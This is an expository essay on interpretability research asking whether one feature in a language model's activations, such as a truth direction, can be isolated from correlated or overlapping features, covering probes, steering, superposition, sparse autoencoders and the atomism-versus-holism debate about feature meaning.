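# Can a single feature in a neural network be identified apart from the features it is associated with?

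## What it takes to single out one feature

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work assumes that a network represents properties of its input, such as "this text is French" or "this statement is true", and that each property has its own place in the network's internal state. If so, researchers can read one property, or turn it up or down, without first understanding the rest of that state. Whether they can isolate one property this way is disputed, because properties often occur together. True statements, for instance, also tend to be plausible.

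A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a given token is a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the activation vector. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line through that space, and a point's position along the line is a single number. The usual hypothesis is that every feature, meaning a property the network itself represents, has a direction, and that an activation's position along it shows how strongly the feature is present.

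The word "feature" is hard to define. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah objects to calling any function of the input a feature, since "car and cat" would then count as much as "car". He also objects to limiting features to what people can put into words, because a network may have found something that people have not. He prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation decomposes into. That is reasonable, but it assumes that features are independent, which is the point at issue.

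Truth will be the standard example here. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", some true and some false, and recorded the activation vectors at the closing punctuation mark. The vectors for true statements separated from those for false ones along a line, which is a candidate "truth direction".

There are several ways to find such a direction. A linear probe is a classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation vector, so that the weighted sum predicts a label, here "true" or "false". The list of weights is a direction. The difference-in-means vector is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones, and it needs no training. A sparse autoencoder, also called a feature dictionary, is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation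 vector from a few entries in a large list of directions. Each entry is called a latent, and someone then has to look at what activates a latent and judge whether it matches truth, or any feature of the network.

Researchers also use directions to change a model's activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding a truth direction should make the model treat a false statement as true. Concept erasure edits the activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen property from them.

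### Three kinds of association

Features can occur together in the data. Marks and Tegmark report that, for statements about which country a city is in, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gives the text. When the statements are negated, the correlation becomes −0.63, because France is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". This kind of association depends on the dataset, so a different dataset can weaken or reverse it.

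Features can also overlap in the directions the network uses to represent them. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition) cannot keep all their directions at right angles, so a reading along one direction also picks up some of whatever else is active (interference). Two features may overlap this way even if they are unrelated and rarely appear in the same text.

Features can also be related by meaning. Anything red is coloured, so no dataset will contain a red thing that isn't. This logical tie does not by itself determine the angle between the two features' directions, though in practice meaning and angle seem to go together. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and grouped the vectors by angle into 30 clusters, which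 they could name by hand. But a story about one vice often contains others, so co-occurrence might account for part of the clustering.

Writers sometimes confuse correlation between features with overlap between their directions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) warns that features correlated with truth keep classifiers from finding the truth direction, but its example is a feature whose direction is not at right angles to that of truth. The two problems need different remedies, as a small calculation shows.

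### A direction that leans

Suppose that a layer represents two features and nothing else. Let a be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be +1 for a plausible statement and −1 for an implausible one. Their directions w_a and w_b have length one and stand at right angles, so there is no overlap. The activation vector is

h = a·w_a + b·w_b

Each value is equally common, and a and b correlate at 0.8, so truth and plausibility agree in nine statements out of ten.

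Now take the difference in means for truth. Among the true statements b averages 0.8, so their average activation is w_a + 0.8·w_b. The average for the false statements is the same vector with its sign reversed. Subtracting gives

2(w_a + 0.8·w_b)

This vector points about 39 degrees (arctan 0.8) away from the truth direction, towards plausibility. Steering with it therefore raises plausibility by 0.8 units for every unit it raises truth. More data would not correct this, because even a million statements would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong direction.

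One remedy is to balance the data so that plausible falsehoods are as common as plausible truths, which brings the correlation to zero and removes the lean. The other is to use a probe that accounts for how the coordinates vary together, such as a least-squares probe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives this probe's weight vector as the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how much each pair of coordinates varies jointly. Marks and Tegmark apply a similar correction to their own difference-in-means probe. In the example, the correction returns w_a exactly. The one statement in ten on which truth and plausibility differ is enough for this, because only the position along w_a gives the right label there.

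Real activations are noisy, however, and noise makes the probe lean toward w_b again, though less than before. If every coordinate has independent random noise of variance σ², the tangent of the angle between the probe and w_a is 0.8σ² / (0.36 + σ²). The angle is 18 degrees when the noise has half the standard deviation of the features (σ² = 0.25) and about 30 degrees when the two are equal. It approaches the original 39 degrees as the noise grows. The probe leans because noise makes the position along w_a imperfect evidence about truth, so the position along w_b, which usually agrees with it, improves the prediction.

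Social scientists know this problem well. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to about zero, but controlling for people's noisy ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33. Larger samples make the problem worse because they increase statistical confidence in the spurious link. Probes can have the same problem even without noise. Fel and colleagues note that training least squares on noisy inputs amounts to ridge regression, the common practice of penalising large weights. A probe trained with this penalty will therefore rely partly on associated features even when the activations are clean.

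The corrected probe did better in the original example, but it can be worse than the difference in means at finding the direction of truth. This happens if we reverse the example, so that truth and plausibility are independent in the data but their directions are only 60 degrees apart. The difference in means is then 2·w_a, which has exactly the right direction. Without noise, the least-squares probe is perpendicular to w_b, which puts it 30 degrees away from w_a. It still reads truth better than w_a does, because plausibility no longer affects the reading.

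In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) borrow terms from neuroimaging, calling the classifier's weights a filter and the difference in means a pattern. They compared the two in image classifiers by planting artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could see which way each image's activation moved when the concept was added. At every convolutional layer they measured, patterns lay closer to the true direction, while filters separated the images better. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a feature's own direction can be almost at right angles to the direction that reads it accurately. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the truth direction as the line perpendicular to the boundary between true and false activations, but when features overlap, that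 line is the filter and may differ from the feature's own direction.

Each tool gives wrong results under a different kind of association, and in a trained network a researcher usually doesn't know the correlations among all the features or the angles between them.

### Four things that "isolating a feature" can mean

People who say that they have isolated a feature may be claiming any of the following:

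- They can read it: some calculation on the activation vector reveals whether the feature is present.
- They have uniquely recovered its direction: the evidence singles out one line, and it is the line the network uses.
- They can change it alone, leaving its associates where they were.
- It has a meaning of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation decomposable when it splits into features and what each one means stays the same whatever values the others take.

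The first three are based on a finer scale. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), grades claims about features by the evidence each claim needs.

| Level | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them |
| L2, accessibility | A stated type of decoder, such as a linear one, gives the feature's value to a stated accuracy |
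| L3, identification | The feature's own direction emerges from the data, up to sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the results of interventions outside the data it came from |

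Reading a feature corresponds to L1 and L2, and recovering it uniquely corresponds to L3. Changing a feature alone is a stricter requirement than L5, which allows other features to change too. No level tests whether a feature has a meaning of its own, so a feature could pass all six tests even if what it stands for depended on its neighbours. Shi and colleagues add that passing one level does not necessarily mean passing the ones below it.

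Reading a feature takes the least data. With only eight stories on each side of a concept pair, the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues sorted unseen stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. (AUROC scores a classifier's ranking: 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 is reversed.) Yet two vectors for the same concept, built from different sets of stories of this size, typically pointed more than 60 degrees apart. With 500 stories a side, they nearly coincided, so the vector became repeatable. But a vector can be perfectly repeatable without recovering the feature, like the leaning vector in the example above.

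Being able to read a feature does not guarantee being able to change it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a nonlinear classifier can find in the activations, but for which steering with the difference in means has no effect. The paper's explanation is that the added direction barely affects the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for the next word.

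Steering can also succeed without revealing which direction the network uses. If the later layers ignore some directions, adding an ignored component to a steering vector produces a different vector with the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument and test it on two models and five traits, including truthfulness. For each trait, they compared the difference in means with the direction of greatest variance. The two vectors were between 71 and 123 degrees apart, but the scores of the steered texts never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment is weaker than the argument, which holds wherever the later layers ignore some directions. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, which is a reasonable suspicion when vectors 123 degrees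 apart have matching effects.

Even perfect recovery of a feature would not settle whether it can be singled out in the third sense. A researcher who had the exact w_a from the first example would still have to remove part of plausibility to erase truth, because plausibility predicts truth nine times in ten.

The days of the week are an awkward case when it comes to meaning. Shi and colleagues cite work which found that the days lie around a circle in a two-dimensional slice of activation space, and that swapping that slice between inputs changes the model's answers. A position along one axis of the circle is easy to read, but it generally doesn't identify a day by itself, because two points on the circle share it. Researchers still disagree about whether the circle is one feature or the result of several correlated ones.

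Researchers and philosophers have drawn four conclusions about features from difficulties like these. Atomists hold that each feature has its own direction and a meaning that doesn't depend on the other features. Holists hold that a feature's meaning is fixed by its relations to many or all of the others. A third view is that the smallest meaningful unit is a small group of related features, such as those for the days of the week. A fourth is that there is no single correct list of features, and that different ways of dividing up the same activations can work equally well.

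## The view that each feature has its own direction and its own meaning

Much of the work with probes and steering vectors assumes atomism. Atomists accept that features occur together and that their directions overlap, but they think this makes a feature harder to measure without changing what it is.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues pair decomposability, the fixed meaning of each feature, with a claim about geometry. The claim is that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi and colleagues write as

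h(x) ≈ f_1(x)·w_1 + f_2(x)·w_2 + … + f_n(x)·w_n

Here x is the input, w_1 is the direction of the first feature, and f_1(x) is that feature's value for this input. The features can be very complicated functions of the text, as truth surely is. Only the step from their values to the activation vector has to be simple.

There are reasons to expect features to have directions. A network mostly multiplies and adds, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has a direction. A more complicated format would take several layers to decode. Word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a single word, also provided early evidence. Elhage and colleagues cite the finding that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

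Olah argues for atomism on the grounds that understanding a network requires it. He compares a trained network to a compiled program without its source code. The program's memory can be in far too many states for anyone to check, so an engineer divides it into variables and works out what each one stands for. Thirty on/off variables have about a billion joint states, but the engineer has only thirty meanings to learn. This works only if each variable keeps its meaning when the others change, because otherwise the engineer would have to consider all billion states. Activation vectors also have too many possible states to study whole, so Olah concludes that researchers have to break them into pieces that they can understand separately.

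This shows what researchers need, but networks may not contain it. Programmers put variables into their programs on purpose, and nothing in training does the same for a network. Olah also grants that a variable's meaning comes from how the program's operations use it. An atomist can accept this because a network's weights are the same for every input, but it means that a feature's direction alone doesn't determine its meaning.

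### What a reading contains

Suppose a researcher reads feature i by taking a weighted sum of the activation vector, with the weights in a vector v. Let ξ be whatever part of the activation the list of features leaves out. Putting the linear representation hypothesis into the weighted sum gives

v·h = (v·w_i)·f_i + Σ (v·w_j)·f_j + v·ξ

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal, the second is interference, and the third is a residual. Another feature adds interference only if its direction overlaps with v and the feature is also present in this input.

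If the directions are independent of one another, a researcher who knows them can choose v at right angles to every direction except w_i, and the interference disappears. In a layer with m dimensions this can work for at most m features. A model with more features than that has to put up with some interference, but the amount from any one feature can be tiny. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. (By a bound that Shi and colleagues quote, no arrangement of a million directions in that space could keep every overlap much below this.)

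Small overlaps become a problem when many of them add up. If k other features are present at full strength and their overlaps are random, interference will typically be about √k/64. With 100 features present, that is 0.16, against a signal of 1. With 4,096 present, it is as large as the signal. So atomism relies on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. Sparsity seems plausible for language. For example, most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King or with music (both examples are from Elhage and colleagues).

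### Two features in one dimension, three in a plane

An example from Shi and colleagues shows that sparsity can make up for even the worst overlap. A layer has one dimension and two features. Each feature is present (1) in a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other, and otherwise absent (0). One feature has the direction +1 and the other −1, so the activation is h = f_1 − f_2.

We can decode h with a ReLU, a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The estimate of f_1 is ReLU(h), and the estimate of f_2 is ReLU(−h). Both estimates are exact when at most one feature is present. When both features are present, they cancel, and both estimates are wrongly zero. This happens in a fraction p² of inputs.

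The usual score for such a decoder is R², the share of a feature's variance that it explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. The mean squared error here is p² and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05, falls to 0.57 at p = 0.3, and is zero at p = 0.5.

The best linear decoder scores 0.5 at every p because half of the variance in h comes from f_2, which a linear decoder cannot separate out. When only f_2 is present and p = 0.05, the decoder estimates f_1 as −0.45 instead of 0. A low linear score is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks a feature. The choice of score also matters, because the same linear reading detects f_1 very well even though it estimates its strength poorly. At p = 0.05, h ranks inputs that have f_1 above inputs that don't with an AUROC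 of 0.98.

Shi and colleagues' other example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so any two directions have a dot product of −1/2. The decoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies a ReLU.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readings along the three directions | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
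| The first and second | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single feature exactly, but when two are present, it recovers the right pair at half their strength. A different decoder can correct the strengths by searching for the smallest non-negative values that would produce the activation, which gives 1, 1, 0. No decoder can recover the features in the last row, because three equally strong features produce the same activation as no features.

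Networks can learn arrangements like these in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in a pentagon. The researchers chose the features and made them independent, and they say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

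### How much room a layer needs

Garg and colleagues show that the number of dimensions a layer needs, if up to k of its n features can be present at once, depends on the decoder. If one linear decoder has to read every feature accurately in every combination of up to k features, the width has to grow nearly as fast as k², times a factor that is logarithmic in n. Older results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a decoder that searches for a sparse solution needs a width of only about k·log(n/k). Raising k from 10 to 100 multiplies the first width by nearly 100 and the second by less than 10.

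The square comes from the worst case, in which the errors from k overlaps all have the same sign. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap then has to be below about ε/k. Overlaps in m dimensions are around 1/√m, so m has to be around (k/ε)². Typically the errors partly cancel, as in the √k estimate above, and a narrower layer would be enough.

Both results favor atomists, because at a fixed k the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. The gap between the two decoders is more awkward for them. The next layer of a network takes weighted sums and applies something like a ReLU, rather than searching for sparse solutions, and Garg and colleagues prove that adding a ReLU to a linear decoder hardly lowers the width needed. (The ReLU did so well in one dimension because R² averages over inputs, and the inputs on which it fails are rare.) So a researcher with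 a search algorithm might recover a feature that the next layer cannot accurately decode in a single step. That feature would really be present in the activations, but the network might have no use for it.

Garg and colleagues also show that an atomist doesn't need features' directions to be at right angles. Two features can have nearly parallel directions and still both be readable, provided that the vector that reads each one is almost perpendicular to the other's direction. This requires long vectors. If all the direction and reading vectors have length close to one, each feature's direction nearly coincides with its reading vector, and different features' directions are almost at right angles.

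### The same features without the overlap

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition is a noisy simulation of a much larger one, which has the same features and a separate neuron for each. They propose defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. If this is right, features overlap only because the network is too small to give each its own neuron. Even "truth" and "plausibility" would have overlapping directions for this reason, not because the two features are connected, and a larger network would separate them without changing either.

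I find this the most attractive argument for atomism and also the hardest to test.

This view assumes that the list of features stays the same as the network grows, but a larger network might use the extra room for new features. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition would disappear in larger networks. They can remove it from their toy networks with a training penalty on large activations, but the penalty makes the network drop the less important features, so the result is not the same set of features without the overlap. They also admit that their definition of a feature is slightly circular.

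### A thousand concept vectors

Hopes of listing a network's features one by one rose sharply in 2023, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its researchers had found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used a feature dictionary to decompose that model's layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. In a blind comparison, a human rater found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024 Anthropic did the same with a full-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers have since found problems with dictionaries, and the best recent evidence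 for atomism comes from a simpler method.

Scherbakov and colleagues began each of their 1,036 concept pairs with a sentence or two describing the contrast. A language model invented a situation and wrote two stories about it, one for each side of the contrast. Using five languages, ten genres and two writer models, the researchers generated 1,000 stories per side, or about two million in all, for roughly $500. The vectors come from six models with eight or nine billion parameters. Because matched stories share their characters and setting, much of what could otherwise bias the vector cancels out.

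Vectors computed from separate halves of the stories point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the three models for which the researchers give the figure, the median similarity between halves was 0.994 to 0.995, a difference of about six degrees. But both halves contain stories by both writer models. When the researchers compared a vector from one writer's stories with a vector from the other's, the median similarity was about 0.87, or 30 degrees. Changing the writer therefore moves the direction much further than the chance differences between samples that account for the six degrees. Each vector still sorted the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993.

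The vectors also detect their concepts in text that wasn't written for the purpose. The researchers took 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages from the web, picked out the texts with the most extreme readings for each concept, and had another language model judge whether the marked words expressed it. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and more than 900 had at least 64. About half of the selected texts passed, which is not a high rate for the most extreme 0.1% of texts, and the test doesn't show what else the vectors respond to. The researchers warn that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

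To test steering, they added each vector while the model answered neutral prompts on the pair's theme. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying on topic and being fluent. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. At the best layer and strength, the averages were 1.18 for Gemma, 1.24 for Qwen and 1.27 for Llama, a real but moderate effect. Stronger steering made the concept more evident but also did more damage to the text. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's answers became repetitive when steered towards the second concept in a pair.

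Differences in vocabulary could explain some of this. A simple word count separates the two sides of a typical pair with an AUROC of 0.986, since only people who admit errors say "sorry". To test this explanation, the researchers took ten pairs, replaced the 60 most telling words in each with neutral nouns, and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a similarity of at least 0.94 to the originals, and the lowest similarity was 0.78. This is fairly strong evidence that most of the vectors capture more than vocabulary.

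#### Telling close neighbours apart

Atomism also requires related concepts to have different directions. In Qwen, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a similarity of 0.943 to the one for empathy versus indifference, which puts them 19 degrees apart. The warmth vector's median similarity to all the other vectors is 0.163. Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether such neighbours are two directions by comparing the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour with the error in estimating the vector from a limited number of stories. The distance was more than 2.4 times the error for every concept in all three models tested.

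So warmth and empathy are not two estimates of the same direction. But this test accounts only for sampling error, and the 30-degree shift between writers is larger than the angle between warmth and empathy. The two may still be distinguishable, because neighbouring vectors may shift together. When the researchers changed the prompt format instead of the writer, the vectors moved mostly along a few shared directions.

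A more basic problem is that two different mixtures of the same underlying features would also pass the test. The 1,036 vectors have a lot in common. In Qwen, six directions account for 64% of their total squared length, and 46 account for 90%. The strongest of the six runs roughly from good to bad, with earning trust at one end and exploitation at the other. If the model represents warmth and empathy as mixtures of a few shared components, an atomist should probably count those components as the features.

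These results are stronger evidence for linearity than for decomposability. If activations are sums of feature directions, then every mixture of features also has a direction, including Olah's "car and cat". The difference in means will find that direction, and with enough stories the direction will be repeatable, detect its concept and steer the model. We would therefore expect success with all 1,036 pairs whether all or only a few of them were basic units.

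### How the other features come back in

One objection to atomism is that reading a feature depends on how often the others are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between two latents of a feature dictionary as the product of the overlap of their directions, how often both are active, and how strong they are when both are active. Two latents with a large overlap therefore don't interfere if they never occur together. A researcher can't determine how much two latents interfere from the angle between their directions alone, and the amount can change with the data. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference acts as noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but can reinforce the signal when they are correlated.

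In the example with one dimension, an activation of 0 can mean that both features are present or that neither is. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, a 0 has about a 0.3% chance of meaning that both are present. If each is present in half of inputs, the chance is 50%. So even in the same network, how strongly a 0 indicates that the features are absent depends on how common they are in the dataset.

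Atomists can reply that this confuses a feature with the evidence for it. In the example, f_1 means the same thing at every p, and only our ability to infer it from h changes. The reply works in the example because we defined f_1 before we looked at h. But in a trained network, researchers have to infer the features from the activations. Atomists therefore need some independent way to say what a feature is, and human labels such as "true" and "false" provide one only if the network's own feature matches the label.

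The other objection, from Scherbakov and colleagues, is that it takes both a concept and its opposite to define a direction. In their example, comparing calm with anxiety gives one vector. Comparing calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, gives a different vector that mostly tracks how pleasant the emotion is, and its interpretation changes if the list of emotions changes.

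Atomism predicts this, so it is less damaging than it sounds. If calm, anxiety and anger each have their own direction, the difference in means is roughly w_calm − w_anxiety for calm and anxiety, and w_calm − w_anger for calm and anger, so the two vectors should differ. Subtracting the second from the first should give w_anger − w_anxiety, the vector for anger and anxiety. Researchers could check this with three sets of stories. If the vectors didn't add up this way even with well-matched stories, that would count against the idea that each emotion contributes a fixed direction.

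Adding the same arbitrary vector to w_calm, w_anxiety and w_anger leaves the differences between them unchanged, so contrasts can show where the directions lie relative to one another but can't determine any of them separately. To find w_calm itself, a researcher needs examples in which calm is absent and nothing has replaced it. Such examples are hard to write, because a character who isn't calm usually feels some other emotion.

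## The view that a feature's meaning depends on its relations to other features

A holist can argue that an emotion gets its meaning from its relations to other emotions. On this view, nothing is missing even if contrasts between emotions can't determine the direction of calm by itself, though an atomist would conclude that something is.

This idea is older than neural networks. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) takes an example from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. The English word "sheep" contrasts with "mutton", the word for the animal's meat. French has no separate word for the meat, so for Saussure "sheep" and the French "mouton" differ in value.

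Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses the philosopher Dresner's definition of holism as the view that relations among all or many of a language's expressions are "constitutive for linguistic expressions to mean what they do". Atomists and holists agree that words with related meanings tend to appear in similar places, but holists also claim that a word wouldn't have its meaning without its relations to other words.

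### Meaning as a set of neighbours

Language models seem to fit this view, because a model that learns only from text has little information except which words occur near each other. Grindrod and colleagues illustrate this with invented counts of how often three animal words appear near three other words.

| Nearby word | Count for "dog" | Count for "cat" | Count for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
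| "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

If we treat each column of counts as a vector, the cosine similarity is 0.61 between "dog" and "cat", 0.21 between "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 between "cat" and "bird". Rotating the whole space can change every number in the table, but it doesn't change these similarities. Grindrod and colleagues therefore look for a word's meaning in its nearest neighbours rather than its coordinates. The more of a word's nearest neighbours two spaces share, the more similarly they represent the word, even if they have different numbers of dimensions.

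Current models give each occurrence of a word its own vector, adjusted to the surrounding text. Grindrod argues that this refines the arrangement of vectors without changing the principle, since occurrences with similar meanings still have vectors that are close together.

### The charge that no two systems could share a meaning

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, makes meaning unstable. A change in one word's meaning would change the meaning of every other word. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary or understand every word in the same way, so no two people would ever mean the same thing, which makes it hard to explain how they could communicate. If features get their meaning in the same way, researchers could not say that two models both have a truth feature, or that one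 model still has the same truth feature after further training.

Holists usually reply that communication needs only similar meanings. Fodor and Lepore answer that any two things are similar in some respect, so the holist has to say which respects matter. In a vector space, which respects matter depends on the choice of dimensions. They also point out that a measure of distance within one space doesn't give us a way to compare two spaces.

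Comparing neighbours gets around the second problem, and Grindrod and colleagues tested how stable neighbours are. They built a simple model from the word counts in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words), then added a Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words and rebuilt it. "Know" appears 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. Its similarity to "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its other similarities also shifted slightly, but its nearest neighbours stayed the same and in the same order. "Glass" appears twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café. Its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter".

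The researchers repeated the test with Word2vec, an early neural network that learns one vector per word. They trained one version on 143 million words of Wikipedia, and the other on the same text plus 21 million words from an encyclopedia of philosophy. "Can" had the same ten nearest neighbours in both versions, though the last two swapped places. "Atomism" appeared 9 times in the first training text and 671 times in the second. The researchers present it as a word that changed noticeably, but seven of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both versions. Some of the change may also be chance, since training Word2vec twice on the same text gives different vectors.

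These results are a good answer to the claim that any change to a language changes everything in it, but they don't show that a word's neighbours constitute its meaning. In the Stein model, the second-nearest neighbour of "know" is "it". In the Wikipedia model, "must" is closer to "can" than "might" is, although confusing "you can leave" with "you must leave" would be a serious misunderstanding. The neighbour lists show which words people use in similar contexts, and such words can differ a lot in meaning.

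### Matching items that have no names

Features are harder to identify by their neighbours than words are. To check whether "know" has the same neighbours in two models, researchers match the neighbouring words by spelling. The neighbours of a truth direction are other directions, which have no spelling to match. If each of those is identified by its own neighbours, the same problem arises again.

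One solution is to match all the items at once. Suppose a second model contains three unlabelled items, X, Y and Z. The similarity is about 0.6 between X and Y, 0.2 between X and Z, and 0.05 between Y and Z. The animal words fit these similarities in only one way, with X as "dog", Y as "cat" and Z as "bird", so the relations alone identify all three. This fails if the pattern is symmetrical. If the days of the week lie evenly around a circle, 14 pairings preserve every distance (seven rotations, each with a mirror image). Finding the right pairing would then require relations to further items, such as "weekend".

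This kind of matching also requires different models to arrange their items in similar ways. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found that they do. In each of 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, they computed the similarity between every pair of words in a set, then measured how closely these similarities matched across models. The similarities matched more closely than word co-occurrence could explain.

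They also looked at how context changes a word's vector. They gave the models a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word, and then prompts that drew attention to something more specific, such as a typical situation involving the concept. A word's displacement is the difference between its vectors under the neutral prompt and a more specific one. Words moved in many different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance.

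The researchers then used one model to predict displacements in another. They took about 1,000 words and held out a fifth of them in the second model. To predict how "dog" moves there, they found the words that move like "dog" in the first model and averaged those words' displacements in the second, weighting closer matches more heavily. The predictions were significantly better than chance. Agreement with the largest Qwen model rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with model size was only 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant.

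Hu and colleagues paired the words in advance. Their results show that relations carry over from one model to another, which is necessary for matching, but they don't show that relations alone would be enough to find the pairs. A stricter test would withhold the word list and count how many words can be matched correctly from the geometry.

### Would independent meanings look any different?

Even a perfect score on the stricter test wouldn't establish holism, because atomism also predicts that models will share their geometry. Suppose that the linear representation hypothesis holds for word vectors, so that the vector x_i of word i is built from features with strengths f_1(i), f_2(i) and so on. If the features' directions have length one and are nearly at right angles, the dot product of two words' vectors is

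x_i · x_j ≈ f_1(i)·f_1(j) + f_2(i)·f_2(j) + …

A table of similarities between features does not include their directions, so two models that represent the same features along completely different directions will have nearly the same table, even if each feature's meaning does not depend on the other features. "Dog" and "cat" would be close in both models because dogs and cats are both furry and both pets.

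Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge the related possibility that a word's meaning determines how people use it, and therefore its position in the space, rather than the reverse. They set this possibility aside, but holists and atomists disagree mainly about whether it is true.

Holists can argue that a language model's features can get their meaning only from their relations to one another. Fodor held that a concept such as "red" gets its content from its connection with red things, a principle that Stainton and Viger (2000) summarise as "meaning is information". A model trained only on text has never encountered a red thing. But its features are also connected with its input. A latent for French text activates when the input is French, whatever other latents the dictionary contains, and an atomist can say that this connection gives the latent its meaning.

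Atomists don't have to claim that a feature could exist alone. On one reading of Fodor, a person could have a single concept and no others. *Lessons in Mentalese*, a review of his book *Concepts* in Times Higher Education, considers this obviously false, because a representation of a property has to be able to combine with others to form a thought. But a concept could need others to be useful without getting its meaning from them.

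To separate the two views, researchers could try to change a feature's neighbours without changing what it responds to. For instance, they could train two models on texts that differ only in how they discuss plausibility, and check whether the later layers use the truth feature differently. A holist would have to say in advance what counts as a change in the truth feature's meaning. If new neighbours are enough, holism is true by definition and the experiment can't test it.

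### Building words out of latents

Feature dictionaries raise a different problem for holism. If "king" activates latents for masculine, royal and leader, its meaning may consist of those parts, and it may be close to "queen" only because the two words share some of them. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view. On this view, when a model processes "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", it might remove "ferocious" from its representation of "lion" and add "cuddly". Holism could still be true if every word were related to every part, but most versions of the feature composition view assume that "breakfast", for example, is unrelated to "man".

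A dictionary rebuilds an activation vector by adding up latents, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that this doesn't imply the latents are parts of the vector's meaning. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be duplicates, and the same strip can help rebuild many words, but no strip is part of what a word means. The analogy doesn't rule out that latents are parts of the vector's meaning, because latents, unlike strips, often respond to something people can recognise, as Grindrod accepts.

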